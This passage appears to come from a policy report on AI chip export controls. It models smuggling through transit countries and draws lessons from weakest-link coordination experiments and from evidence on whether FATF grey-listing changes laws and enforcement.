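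The traders' government gets only part of their profit, but even a modest share may outweigh a harm that falls mostly on other countries. Gnutzmann, McCarthy and Unger (2010), in *Dancing with the devil*, argue that this is why some countries tolerate money laundering. A single country that fails to enforce the rules can attract the proceeds of crime from everywhere. If it is small, it suffers only a tiny share of the harm from that crime but keeps the benefits of the investment. Rawlings and Unger (2005), in *Competing for Criminal Money*, show in a model that a country can raise its national output by competing for such money. The argument may be even stronger for chips, because laundered money finances crime that can reach the country tolerating the laundering, whereas a transit country may see no harm to itself in a Chinese company training a larger model.

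A transit country that profits from smuggling has conflicting interests, and assuring it of its partners' effort can make its behaviour worse. In the earlier three-country example, a transit country that was sure of its partners' effort stayed at its own preferred level of 1. But when smugglers can choose their route, stricter checks elsewhere bring the country more business. A promise that all its neighbours will tighten their checks may then lead it to relax its own.

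Some transit countries, however, may have a selfish reason to enforce the rules. A country with little smuggling revenue and a large lawful chip trade could lose more from a supplier's suspicion than its traders earn from diversion, provided that the suspicion reduced its supply of chips.

### Controls that work despite leaks

A buyer with a fixed budget gets about 9% fewer chips if he has to pay a 10% mark-up, and 29% fewer if the mark-up is 40%. If newer models halve a chip's value every two years, a six-month delay also reduces the value of each chip he gets by about 16%. A government that wants to keep a rival behind may find these losses worth imposing even if every smuggling route stays open, but one that wants to keep the rival from getting any advanced chips will see them as failure.

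Varian's model of an adversary shows when a defender can do better than that. The chance that a system fails depends on the attacker's effort minus the defender's, and each side weighs the cost of a unit of effort against what it has at stake. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep him out. If it is lower for the attacker, the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to make as much effort as he can. Governments should therefore prefer checks that cost them little and smugglers a great deal. For example, it probably costs a government less to ask a buyer to show a working data centre than it costs a smuggler to build a fake one. But the model has only one defender, whereas chip controls also depend on people a supplier state does not direct, such as Malaysian customs officers.

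Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is sceptical of the controls, but accepts evidence that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources, despite leaks and reports of widespread smuggling. It mainly objects that developers can get more out of the chips they have, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. That objection would apply even if every customs service were perfect, so it is separate from the route model, which concerns how much compute a rival gets.

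Other sources of compute also limit what stricter borders can achieve. If the buyer could rent equivalent chips abroad for 12% more than the lawful price of owning them, raising the premium on every smuggling route to 40% would increase the premium he pays only from 10% to 12%, because he would rent instead. Renting is in effect a fifth route, and combining many weaker chips may be a sixth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume the ability to block both and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide these abilities.

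### Control at the factory

Nearly all advanced chips come from the same few firms, so the supply reaching transit countries is controlled upstream, unlike the water that reaches the islanders. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes using that concentration to track every chip from fabrication until it is installed in a controlled facility.

A supplier can therefore create the capacity limits that make the laxest country matter less. Suppose that smugglers can at first divert any number of chips through any of the four countries, and the buyer gets 50,000 at an average mark-up of 10%. If the supplier states then cap sales so that no more than 10,000 chips can leak through each country, the buyer gets only 40,000, at an average mark-up of almost 24%. This works without any transit country changing its enforcement, because even the laxest can leak only the chips it receives.

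In practice, the supplier does not know how many of a country's chips are for smugglers. A cap low enough to stop diversion may also leave legitimate data centres short of chips, while a higher one leaves room for false orders. A cap also does nothing about chips already sold, or about buyers who rent time on chips that never move. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists further options, including a registry of individually numbered chips, audits each time chips change hands, and on-chip features that verify location. Reliable location checks would reduce the need for local customs officers, but someone would still have to act when a chip turned up in the wrong place.

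Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines that screen luggage could refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't. This would protect their own planes and make the others lose business. Supplier states could similarly make a country's access to chips depend on its enforcement.

### Telling the cases apart

The most useful evidence is probably the premium on smuggled chips, meaning the difference between a chip's price in the restricted market and its price where sales are free. The premium is a better measure than the smuggled price alone because a worldwide shortage raises prices in both markets. If all the chips can go through the laxest country, a surge in demand leaves the premium roughly unchanged. If each route has limited capacity, the premium rises as buyers turn to more expensive routes. With a limit of 20,000 chips per route, an increase in demand from 50,000 to 70,000 would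 bring the 40% route into use.

| Sign | One country can carry all the traffic | Each route has a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Routes in use at once | One, or several that cost about the same | Several, at clearly different costs |
| After one route closes | Traffic moves to the next cheapest, and the total barely falls | Premium rises, and the total falls once the other routes are full |
| After a surge in demand | Premium hardly changes | Premium rises |
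| After a cut in lawful supply to one country | Traffic moves elsewhere at little extra cost | Fewer chips arrive, or they cost more |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Smugglers may use several routes merely to spread their risk, and traffic may appear to fall after a route is closed because the new route hasn't been discovered yet. Measurements of displacement in other fields can show how quickly evasion tends to move, but not how much more traffic each chip route could carry.

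A transit government's motives are harder to observe. If it tightens enforcement once its neighbours have credibly done so, mistrust of them was probably holding it back. If it does so after receiving scanners and training, it probably lacked the means. If it relaxes its checks as its neighbours tighten theirs, or acts only when suppliers threaten to withhold chips, it more likely has a stake in the smuggling trade.

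Seizure figures are a poor guide to which countries smugglers are using, because they rise both when officers look harder and when more contraband passes through. Court cases reveal more but come late. In American cases involving shipments through Malaysia and Singapore, investigators pieced together the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards, according to *5G CATS* (2026). By then the smugglers may have been using another country for some time.

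## Laboratory experiments on raising the lowest effort

Countries that all want the same level of enforcement can still settle at any common level below it, and theory alone does not say which. Economists have studied the question by having students play for small sums of money. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the experiment that most later ones copy, now known as the minimum-effort game. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which represents effort, without talking to the others. The experimenters then pay each player:

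payoff = $0.20 × lowest effort in the group − $0.10 × own effort + $0.60

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 earns only $0.10. Nobody profits from a low minimum in this game, so the only good reason to pick a low number is the fear that someone else will.

That fear grows with the size of the group, as in the earlier example of eight countries. If the others will each choose either 7 or 1, a player with one partner needs to be 50% sure that his partner will choose 7 before it is the better choice for him. With 15 others, he needs to be more than 95% sure of each.

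### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck and colleagues had seven groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University play ten rounds, and announced only the lowest number after each. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that choices varied widely at first, but that 72% of the players came down to 1 within ten rounds. Some of the same students later played in pairs. When the pairs were fixed, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds, even though effort had just collapsed in their large groups. When they changed partners every round, their efforts drifted without a clear trend. A small group therefore doesn't seem to be enough unless the same players keep dealing with each other.

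Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, compiled the lowest effort in the fifth round from several experiments of this kind:

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

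Adding a single player makes a great difference, and groups of six already do badly. Chip controls involve more than six governments, but they are probably a weaker-link good and so less fragile. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran games with groups of nine in which pay depended on the middle effort instead of the lowest. According to Crawford, nearly all of these groups converged on the middle effort from the first round. Where the least diligent country matters less, governments may therefore be more likely to stay at their starting level than to fall to the lowest one.

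### Higher rewards and cheaper effort

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether a group that has already failed can recover. They put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into 58 imaginary firms of four employees. In each of 30 rounds, every employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each hour cost him 5 pesetas of experimental money, and he received a bonus for every hour worked by the employee in his firm who worked least. For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6 pesetas. At that rate, going from 0 to 10 hours cost an employee 50 pesetas whatever the others did, and left him only 10 pesetas better off if all three colleagues did the same. By the tenth round, at least one employee was choosing zero hours in 45 of the 58 firms.

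The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 pesetas in 48 firms, and ten rounds later the lowest effort had risen in 33 of them. A large increase worked no better than a small one. Among firms where the lowest effort had been zero, all four employees reached 40 hours in 8 of the 14 that got a smaller increase and in 7 of the 24 whose bonus rose to 14 pesetas. Ten control firms, which heard the old bonus announced again, did not improve. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal to everyone to raise their effort at the same time.

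In firms whose bonus was later cut from 14 to 10, the average minimum effort kept rising. In those whose bonus went back to 6, it dropped sharply but stayed above its original level. Raising the bonus ten rounds later was slightly less effective.

Larger groups may not keep such gains. In the middle of their game, Van Huyck and colleagues let the groups of 14 to 16 play with free effort. By the fifth round, 96% of the players chose 7. Once effort cost money again, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. The difference may be due to group size or to the players' earlier experience. A player who picks 7 when it is free gives the others little reason to expect the same when it is expensive, whereas the employees in Brandts and Cooper's firms had always had to pay for their effort.

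The cost of effort matters in practice, even though in theory the same equilibria exist at any cost below the benefit. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) cites Goeree and Holt as evidence that even pairs can fail to reach the best outcome if that cost is high enough. By making enforcement cheaper for the country that receives them, scanners and training might therefore also make its partners more confident that it will enforce the controls.

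### Seeing what others do

A peer review mainly produces information about who is doing what. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, tested whether such information helps, using the same imaginary firms. In some firms, employees saw all four effort levels after each round, while in others they saw only the lowest. When the bonus rose from 6 to 10 after a history of failure, firms with full information were more likely to recover. When the bonus fell from 10 to 6 after a history of success, the extra information did not affect whether firms returned to low effort.

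The explanation seems to be that when the bonus rises, some employees increase their effort at once and others hesitate, so the minimum may not move. If everyone can see that two colleagues have gone to 40 hours, the hesitant employees have a reason to follow and the leaders have a reason to persist. If they see only the minimum, both groups may conclude that nothing has changed.

In Brandts and Cooper's earlier experiment, where employees also had full information, the screen listed the four effort levels from highest to lowest without saying whose they were, and the firms still recovered. Peer review of chip enforcement might therefore help by publicising which countries have improved, as well as by embarrassing those that have not.

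Information alone is probably not enough. Van Huyck and colleagues announced every player's effort in a few of their large groups, which seems to have made little difference. The firms that recovered had both the information and a new bonus to prompt them.

A message can also prompt people to raise their effort. In another version of the experiment, a manager could raise the bonus or write to the employees. Brandts and Cooper, in *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, found that communication did more than higher pay to lead firms out of failure. The most effective managers asked for high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it, and implied that the employees were being paid well. But Riedl and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, find that communication and leadership reliably help only very small groups, with mixed results in somewhat larger ones. The appeal to mutual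 gain also has to be believable. It was true for the employees in these firms, but it would be false for a transit country that loses more from strict enforcement than it gains.

### Growing from a small group

Since pairs nearly always succeed, Weber tried to build large groups out of them. For each session he assembled 12 students, had two of them play for five or six rounds, and then added the others, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen the minimum in every earlier round, while in three they had waited in another room and did not know it. Five more groups started with all 12 players.

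The table gives the lowest effort in each group in the fourth round with all 12 playing.

| How the group formed | Lowest effort in each group |
|---|---|
| Started with 12 players | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, newcomers knew the record | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, newcomers did not know the record | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the groups with informed newcomers kept a minimum of 7 as they grew from two players to 12, while no group that began at full size achieved that minimum. With so few groups the evidence is only suggestive, and growth failed about as often as it worked. Minimums fell 34 times, and 24 of those drops coincided with someone joining. Members of one group came to expect this and lowered their effort by one before each arrival. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let four students decide how fast to expand their groups. All four expanded too fast and saw the minimum drop, but two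 started again more slowly and reached 12 players with minimums of 6 and 7.

Players can also build such groups themselves. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, they could leave a group or merge with another, and larger groups offered higher rewards. Large groups with high effort emerged in most experimental communities. These grew from small groups that had established a norm of full effort and did not overreact to an occasional lapse. Most doubters eventually conformed.

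These experiments lend some support to starting chip enforcement with a small club of governments, and to letting later members see its record before they join. But Weber's newcomers had the same payoffs as his first two players and so were no less willing, whereas the countries that join a real club last are likely to be those that least wanted to join. Outsiders also had no effect on Weber's first pair, who earned the full reward from their own efforts while ten people watched. A club of three strict governments would not be protected in this way, because smugglers can use a fourth country from the first day. To benefit from its own diligence, the club would have to limit the chips that outsiders receive.

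### Choosing partners and excluding laggards

Riedl and colleagues ran the minimum-effort game for 30 rounds at Maastricht University, with groups of eight and of 24. In some groups, everyone had to interact with everyone else. In others, players chose their partners as well as their effort, and two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's payoff in these groups depended on the lowest effort among that player and their partners, multiplied by the share of the group the player interacted with.

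This gives players a reason to drop a partner whose effort is far below theirs. In a group of eight where seven players choose effort 7 and one chooses 1, a player at 7 earns 10 points if he deals with everyone, but 111 if he refuses the player at 1. If the lowest player chooses 6 instead, refusing him raises a player's earnings only from 110 to 111.

| Players in the group | Average minimum, no choice of partners | Average minimum, choice of partners |
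|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

The results for 24 players come from only three groups of each kind, but the difference is very large. When players could choose their partners, total earnings were about 45% higher in groups of eight and 64% higher in groups of 24.

In the groups of eight, when a partner's effort was below a player's own and the lowest in that player's circle, the player cut the partner off 39% of the time. Players almost never cut off anyone whose effort was at least equal to their own. Of the lowest contributors whom someone had excluded, 72% then raised their effort, and most kept offering to deal with the player who had refused them. The others then let them back in, and from the ninth round on, at least 94% of all possible partnerships were active. So exclusion was mostly temporary, and once everyone had reached an effort of 7, the threat of it was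 enough to keep them there. In one group of 24, however, a player repeatedly lowered his effort until some of the others permanently refused to deal with him.

In about half of the cases, the player who cut off a partner earned less in the short run than he would have by keeping that partner. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), adds that choosing partners helps even when the excluded player loses nothing material.

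Among these remedies, exclusion is the closest to FATF's grey list. In both cases, each party decides for itself whether to keep dealing with the laggard, and can resume once the laggard has improved. Players in the Maastricht experiment were identified by fixed letters and could see each other's past effort, much as a published evaluation identifies each country. But a player could cut someone off and take them back within minutes, whereas FATF's process takes years.

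A fixed rule can replace these private decisions. In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) found that contributions rose in teams whose lowest contributor faced exclusion. They reported that the rule worked especially well in teams whose output depended on the average or highest effort, rather than the lowest.

The threat probably has to last. Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2015) studied exclusion and probation in a weakest-link game and titled their paper *Team Production benefits from a Permanent Fear of Exclusion*. In six of the ten eight-player groups in the Maastricht experiment, at least one player cut his effort in the last few rounds, when there was little time left to punish him. A country that leaves a list and expects no further review for a decade might also cut its effort.

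*Highly flexible neighborhood promotes efficient coordination* (2020) finds that freedom to change partners helps high-effort players find each other. In networks where everyone is connected through one central player, this freedom also weakens that player's ability to coordinate the rest, which offsets part of the benefit. The United States has such a central position in the supply of AI chips, and it would have less influence over transit countries if they could easily find other suppliers.

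The Maastricht game makes exclusion look easier than it would be for chips, because a player who refused to deal with a laggard was safe from him even if the player's other partners still dealt with him. A supplier state that stops selling chips to a country is not protected in this way if a neighbour re-exports the same chips there. Riedl and colleagues acknowledge that disease can similarly reach a country through a third one, but think this unlikely if careful countries deal only with each other.

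### Unequal players

In the games of Van Huyck, Brandts and Cooper, Weber, and Riedl, all players in a group had the same payoffs and were better off when everyone made the highest effort. These games therefore mostly test remedies for mistrust. A few changes to the payoffs show how the same remedies would work on a player with different interests.

A player whose effort costs him $0.25 per unit instead of $0.10, perhaps because his customs service is weak, earns $0.55 if everyone chooses 1 but only $0.25 if everyone chooses 7. Like the transit country in the earlier three-country example, he will not raise his effort just because he is sure the others will, so information, encouraging messages and a successful founding group will not change his choice. A higher reward could, but its size now matters, because it would have to exceed $0.25 for each unit of the minimum, up from $0.20 in the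 original game.

Exclusion could still persuade this player to choose 7. Under the Maastricht rule, a player who chooses 1 earns $0.55 multiplied by the share of the group that still deals with him. If more than about 55% of the others refuse to deal with him, he would rather choose 7 and earn $0.25. An ordinary player doesn't need this pressure, because he wants to choose 7 as soon as he trusts the others to do the same.

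It is harder to get a player to raise his effort if he profits from smuggling. Suppose his effort costs the usual $0.10 per unit, but traders pay him $0.20 for every unit by which he falls short of the others. With everyone else at 7, he earns $1.90 by staying at 1. If the whole group then excludes him, he still gets $1.20 from the traders, barely less than the $1.30 he would get for full effort. If the traders paid $0.25 per unit, he would accept exclusion and keep smuggling. Exclusion works far better if it also ends the smuggling income, as a refusal to sell him chips might, provided that his traders cannot buy them in a neighboring country.

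A laboratory also makes effort easy to supply and observe. A student can go from 1 to 7 by typing a different number, while a government may have to pass a law, train inspectors and bring cases to court. Experimenters know each player's effort exactly, but assessors have to infer a country's effort from records that it largely supplies itself. In 2022, List and Shah's *The Impact of Team Incentives on Performance in Graduate School* reported two pilot trials in slightly more realistic conditions, with more than 250 graduate mathematics students. List and Shah tied rewards in some study groups of three or four to the weakest member's result, and found that such incentives can affect test scores. These students had to learn mathematics to raise their group's minimum, and some presumably found it harder than others, but no outside buyer was paying them to fail.

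## Statistical evidence on whether grey-listing changes laws and enforcement

The best evidence that grey-listing works comes from Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who studied how quickly countries made it a crime to finance terrorism. This evidence is about laws because, outside the laboratory, passing a law is the easiest part of a government's effort to observe.

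### Laws against financing terrorism

In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse traced this concern to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most of the money reached the hijackers through ordinary bank transfers, which no bank flagged as suspicious. Fewer than ten countries then had a law against financing terrorism. Others passed laws soon afterwards, but many of these had large gaps. Only about 20 countries had what Morse counts as a strong law by 2009, but more than 100 had one by 2015.

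FATF began publishing its present list in February 2010. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, concludes that the list significantly increased the number of countries with strong laws against terrorist financing. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF would later list had such a law, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. Five years after listing, the probability that a country had one was almost 100%, compared with about 25% for unlisted countries over the same period.

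Morse also reports that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. This is probably a ratio of adoption speeds, as in duration models, since the two percentages differ only by a factor of four. If 25% of unlisted countries adopt a law over 60 months at a steady rate, about 0.5% of those still without one do so each month. At eight times that rate, 90% would have a law after 60 months, so the eightfold difference is roughly consistent with the percentages.

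An effect this large is hard to dismiss as chance, but it concerns changes in law, which governments can make fairly easily. FATF told the listed countries what was wrong with their laws and kept them on the list until they fixed the problems. A parliament can pass a law in a few weeks without putting any money launderer out of business. The equivalent for chips would be a new statute against unlicensed re-export. Morse's result is good evidence that a list could produce that statute, but much weaker evidence about whether customs officers would then inspect shipments.

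### What changed in 2010

FATF might also tend to list governments that already intend to reform, in which case the list would get credit for laws that were coming anyway. The list's origin makes this less likely. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments called for stricter financial regulation, and FATF responded partly by toughening its treatment of countries that fell short, as Morse's *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade* (2019) describes. The list therefore appeared when it did because of a banking crisis, not because of the legislative plans of Greece or Indonesia, two of the first countries on it. Researchers can compare the same countries before and after 2010, and compare the change in listed countries with the change elsewhere over the same years.

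Fixed grade thresholds also left less room for politics. At least 18 official US allies have appeared on the list, according to Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, as reported in Zerden's review of it, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (2022).

FATF does not list countries at random. It gives them time to improve first, so the listed countries are those that did badly and then failed to fix enough of their problems. They also tend to be poorer. Joosten, Bogers and colleagues compared the compliance scores of 196 countries in *Predictors for compliance with anti-terrorist financing standards* (2019) and found that income per person was the most important predictor.

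This difference probably makes Morse's result more convincing. The listed countries passed strong laws sooner than the others, even though we would expect them to do so later if richer countries generally comply better. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, took much longer than many listed countries.

Finding unlisted countries that resemble the listed ones is harder. Some unlisted countries without a strong law were rich ones like Germany, whose other grades kept them off the list and whose governments had little reason to hurry. Others had financial sectors too small for FATF to give them priority. Neither group is a good guide to what Indonesia or the Philippines would have done if FATF had not listed them. A better test would compare countries whose grades fell just short of the threshold with those that just crossed it, since much of the difference between them is due to chance.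 The comparison would have to include every country that crossed the threshold, whether or not FATF later listed it, because otherwise countries that reformed in time to avoid listing would drop out of the sample.

FATF also pressed countries through a separate initiative that checked whether all jurisdictions had made terrorist financing a crime, after which many strengthened their laws (FATF 2019). Morse's article cites results for FATF's own members from 2015. Because the initiative covered both listed and unlisted countries, it might explain part of the worldwide increase and why the unlisted countries eventually caught up. It is a poor explanation for the gap that had opened between the two groups before then.

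### Reforms made out of fear of the list

Comparing listed with unlisted countries can also understate what a list achieves. Suppose 40 countries receive bad grades, and half of them reform in time to stay off the list. FATF lists the other 20, and 18 of these reform later. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that 90% of listed countries and 100% of unlisted ones reformed, so listing would seem to make reform slightly less likely. But if only 10 of the 40 would have reformed without any list, the threat and the listing together produced 28 extra reforms.

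Morse found a large difference in favour of listed countries despite this bias, so the whole system may have had a larger effect on laws than her comparison shows. The same bias could hide a real effect on enforcement in any study that looks only at what happens after listing. A list for chip controls would also look like a failure if the threat of listing worked well, because the list would be short and consist mainly of the countries least willing or able to improve.

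### Whether banks carry the pressure

Morse argues that FATF's list works through banks. Regulators expect banks to look more closely at risky customers, and fine banks that don't, but largely let them decide who is risky. Banks can easily add FATF's list to their risk models. The resulting delays, charges and closed accounts hurt the listed country's own banks. Those banks then press their government to pass whatever law will get the country removed from the list.

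In support of this, Morse finds that listed countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most to them. According to Zerden, Morse's book also traces how bankers in Thailand and the Philippines came to support new legislation. The pattern of compliance fits her argument, but countries with large international banking sectors probably also have more financial lawyers and better regulators, so they might write new laws faster under any kind of pressure. FATF can also apply pressure directly. Morse reports that Turkey, a FATF member, faced possible suspension as well as listing.

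Bankers need only believe that a listing will be expensive, and researchers dispute whether it is. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in the Inter-American Development Bank working paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, find that money flowing into a country falls after listing. They also cite work by Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) showing that such estimates depend on which countries are in the sample and how researchers define listing. Morse is writing a paper with Case-Ruchala and Nance on how banks use the list, according to her CV (2024). The effect on laws doesn't depend on who is right, because a government might legislate to avoid a loss that would never have happened.

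### Reports, convictions and confiscations

If grey-listing improves enforcement, the effect should eventually show in the number of suspicious transactions banks report, in investigations and convictions, and in the money courts confiscate. There are almost no causal estimates of its effect on these outcomes. Morse did not test whether the list reduces money laundering or terrorist financing, and Zerden notes that Morse calls this a crucial question for further research. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise caution that their results concern pressure on governments and banks, not whether laundering has decreased.

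The limited evidence gives little reason to assume that enforcement follows from law. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that FATF rates 96% of states compliant or largely compliant with its instruction to make money laundering a crime. Because nearly every country passes, the rating can't be used to tell which governments prosecute. Leaked files from HSBC's Swiss bank showed its staff helping clients hide 180.6 billion euros from tax authorities. In 2019, FATF itself concluded that many countries had strengthened their laws on terrorist financing, but that most still had to do more to put its standards into practice effectively.

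A more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. *From Checklists to Change* (Balina, Spyra and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 study by Unger and Ferwerda that found no strong correlation between high FATF technical scores and either less crime or more successful prosecution. Reforms could still have an effect, because countries with more laundering may both prosecute more of it and face more pressure to improve their laws, which would obscure any correlation. But if good laws reliably led to good enforcement, one would expect the relationship to be easier to see.

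Reports of suspicious transactions are the easiest of these outcomes to count and probably the easiest to inflate. A bank worried about a fine can report every unusual payment and leave the police to sort through them. Balina and colleagues cite Levi and Reuter's warning that too many reports can overwhelm investigators without producing more enforcement.

*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (2025) examined the relationship in the European Union. It compared countries with each other and also followed each country over time, which removes the effect of lasting national differences such as the rules on when a bank must report. Its initial results fit a curve of this form:

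convictions = a × reports^b, with b between 0 and 1

More reports are associated with more convictions, but the increase gets smaller with each additional report. To illustrate, if convictions rose with the square root of reports, a country would need four times as many reports to double its convictions. The result held after controlling for the size of the police force and the shadow economy, but it looks less secure after controlling for time, because reports and convictions could both have risen over the years for unrelated reasons. So even if grey-listing were shown to increase reporting, its effect on convictions could be small.

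FATF's action plans make these counts even harder to interpret. A country like Nigeria, whose plan called for it to pass on more intelligence, has a strong reason to produce more files, whether or not prosecutors can use them. Lancaster University's *Strengthening Nigeria's anti-money laundering framework* observes that investigations and prosecutions there have not led to a corresponding number of convictions. Convictions are better evidence because prosecutors have to persuade a court, but a government that needs them quickly can prosecute small cases and leave the large launderers alone.

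Fines are even weaker evidence about the listed countries, because large fines mainly reflect how strict a few financial centres are with global banks. Morse said in her talk that fines worldwide for failures in anti-laundering controls came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. The United States fined HSBC alone $1.9 billion in 2012. The other countries she names as having imposed large fines on banks are Britain, Australia, Singapore, Ireland and Panama. Of these, only Panama has been on the grey list.

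Governments everywhere intercept only a small share of illicit funds, between 0.1% and 1.1% according to estimates cited by Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025). Even if confiscations doubled after a country was listed, about 98% or more of the money would remain untouched. For chip controls, the equivalent measure would compare the chips a country seizes with the chips that pass through it, but the number passing through is usually unknown.

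### Effectiveness grades

Most countries have only one set of FATF effectiveness grades, so researchers cannot yet compare those grades before and after listing to measure whether enforcement improves. FATF introduced the grades only in 2013 and has evaluated each country about once a decade. Between evaluations it can raise a country's grades for technical compliance, but it does not regrade effectiveness. The second sets will come from the current round, which began in late 2025, according to Lagarda and Verastegui.

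When those grades arrive, listed countries will probably appear to have improved even if listing had no effect. Some countries get unusually bad grades because their assessors were strict or made mistakes, or because they had a bad year. FATF selects countries for their bad grades, so some were merely unlucky and will tend to get better grades next time, an effect called regression to the mean.

A simplified example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a group of countries all enforce their laws equally well, and each has an even chance of a low grade on each of the 11 outcomes. On average, a country gets 5.5 low grades. Half of the countries get six or more, which was enough to trigger a review in the last round, and this half averages about 6.9. If the assessors return ten years later and nothing has changed, the same countries will average 5.5, and half of them will no longer meet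 the threshold. Real grades are less random than this, since a country with a weak police force will tend to do badly on several outcomes, and to do so again in the next round. But a fall from 6.9 low grades to 5.5 could easily be mistaken for the result of successful reform.

Researchers could correct for this by following countries with equally bad first grades that FATF did not list. FATF may have unintentionally created such a group in October 2024 when it raised its financial-sector threshold, because some countries between the old and new thresholds have probably avoided a review they would have faced before. If their effectiveness improves as much as it did in similar countries under the old rule, the list has probably contributed little. However, the group may be very small, and FATF can still choose to list a country below the threshold.

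Regression to the mean is a less serious problem for Morse's study, because a country's laws rarely change by chance from one year to the next. It would be a serious problem for a chip review that graded countries on a few inspections and then reported that the lowest-graded countries had improved.

### Terrorism in listed countries

Jessica Davis, a specialist in terrorist financing, has studied how grey-listing relates to terrorism, the harm that the rules are supposed to prevent. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) reports preliminary results from her doctoral research at Carleton University. She used Morse's data on listings, extended to 2018, and counted terrorist attacks and the resulting deaths and injuries in each country each year. Because a few countries suffer very many attacks and most suffer few or none, she used negative binomial regression, which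 suits such uneven counts. She allowed three years for reforms to take effect, but terrorism was still increasing in listed countries at that point, and the result was statistically significant in seven of her eight models.

Davis controlled for earlier attacks, which partly answers the objection that violent countries are more likely to be listed. She also controlled for the quality of regulation, remittances, whether the government was autocratic, and the year in which the country signed the international convention against terrorist financing. These controls cannot account for a war that begins after the listing. Syria and Yemen were both on the first list in 2010, and within five years both were in civil war for reasons unrelated to FATF. A few such cases can greatly affect a count of attacks. One can't say that listing made terrorism worse, or even that it failed to help, without knowing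 how much terrorism these countries would have suffered if they had not been listed.

The data have two further limits. With a three-year lag, figures that end in 2018 can test only listings up to 2015, when FATF still judged most countries mainly on their laws. The study also counts attacks in the listed country, but money that passes through that country may fund attacks elsewhere. If Kuwait stopped its residents from funding a group in Syria, the benefit would appear in Syria's figures. A study of chip enforcement would face the same difficulty, because stricter checks in Malaysia would reduce the number of chips in China.

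Davis's findings count against the claim that grey-listing soon makes a country visibly safer. She does not conclude that governments should abandon the process, and she describes her analysis as a starting point.

By contrast, her earlier paper, *Measuring the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Financing Legislation on Terrorist Activity* (Davis, 2024), found that legislation against terrorist financing reduced the number of attacks and the number of people killed and injured. The result surprised her because most critics think such policies achieve little. The proposed explanation is that the laws force terrorists to hide their money and settle for cheaper, smaller attacks. Lone actors, who need little money, were responsible for half of the 75 plots against Western countries linked to the Islamic State between 2014 and 2016.

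But she used the date each country joined the international convention as a rough proxy for when it had a good law. Most countries had joined by 2009, when Morse counted only about 20 with strong laws. Countries that joined early may also have been more stable or more cooperative in other ways. The two results don't really contradict each other, because one concerns a treaty that governments chose to join and the other a list they tried to avoid. Neither shows how a strong law adopted under pressure affects terrorism.

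### After a country leaves the list

By October 2024, 85 countries had completed their reforms, or 76% of those FATF had publicly identified. The rate was 73% in June 2023, when Maslen reported 72 out of 98. Although high, this success rate mostly reflects how many countries FATF has listed recently. A country normally stays on the list until FATF is satisfied with it, so nearly every country that doesn't give up will eventually count as a success.

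Whether the improvement lasts is more informative. FATF's past announcements show that 11 of the 18 countries on the list after October 2026 had previously been listed and removed: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Venezuela and Vietnam. The current list exaggerates how common relisting is, because it leaves out countries that reformed and stayed off. Still, this many repeat listings show that leaving the list does not guarantee that a country's problems are solved for good.

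These 11 countries may not have repealed or neglected their reforms. All of them had left the list by 2018, most before FATF had graded them on effectiveness. Many may have passed the laws required by the old test, then failed a new test of whether those laws worked. In Uganda's case, even the laws fell short. Uganda brought in a series of acts and regulations before it left the list in 2017, but Maslen reports that it returned because of an evaluation that rated it non-compliant on 21 of the 40 recommendations. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025) for the more pessimistic view that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

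Countries may also reduce their efforts after removal from the grey list if their next evaluation is a decade away, as the Maastricht experiment suggested. FATF's new, shorter evaluation cycle may help, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

The table sets out the best available estimate for each outcome.

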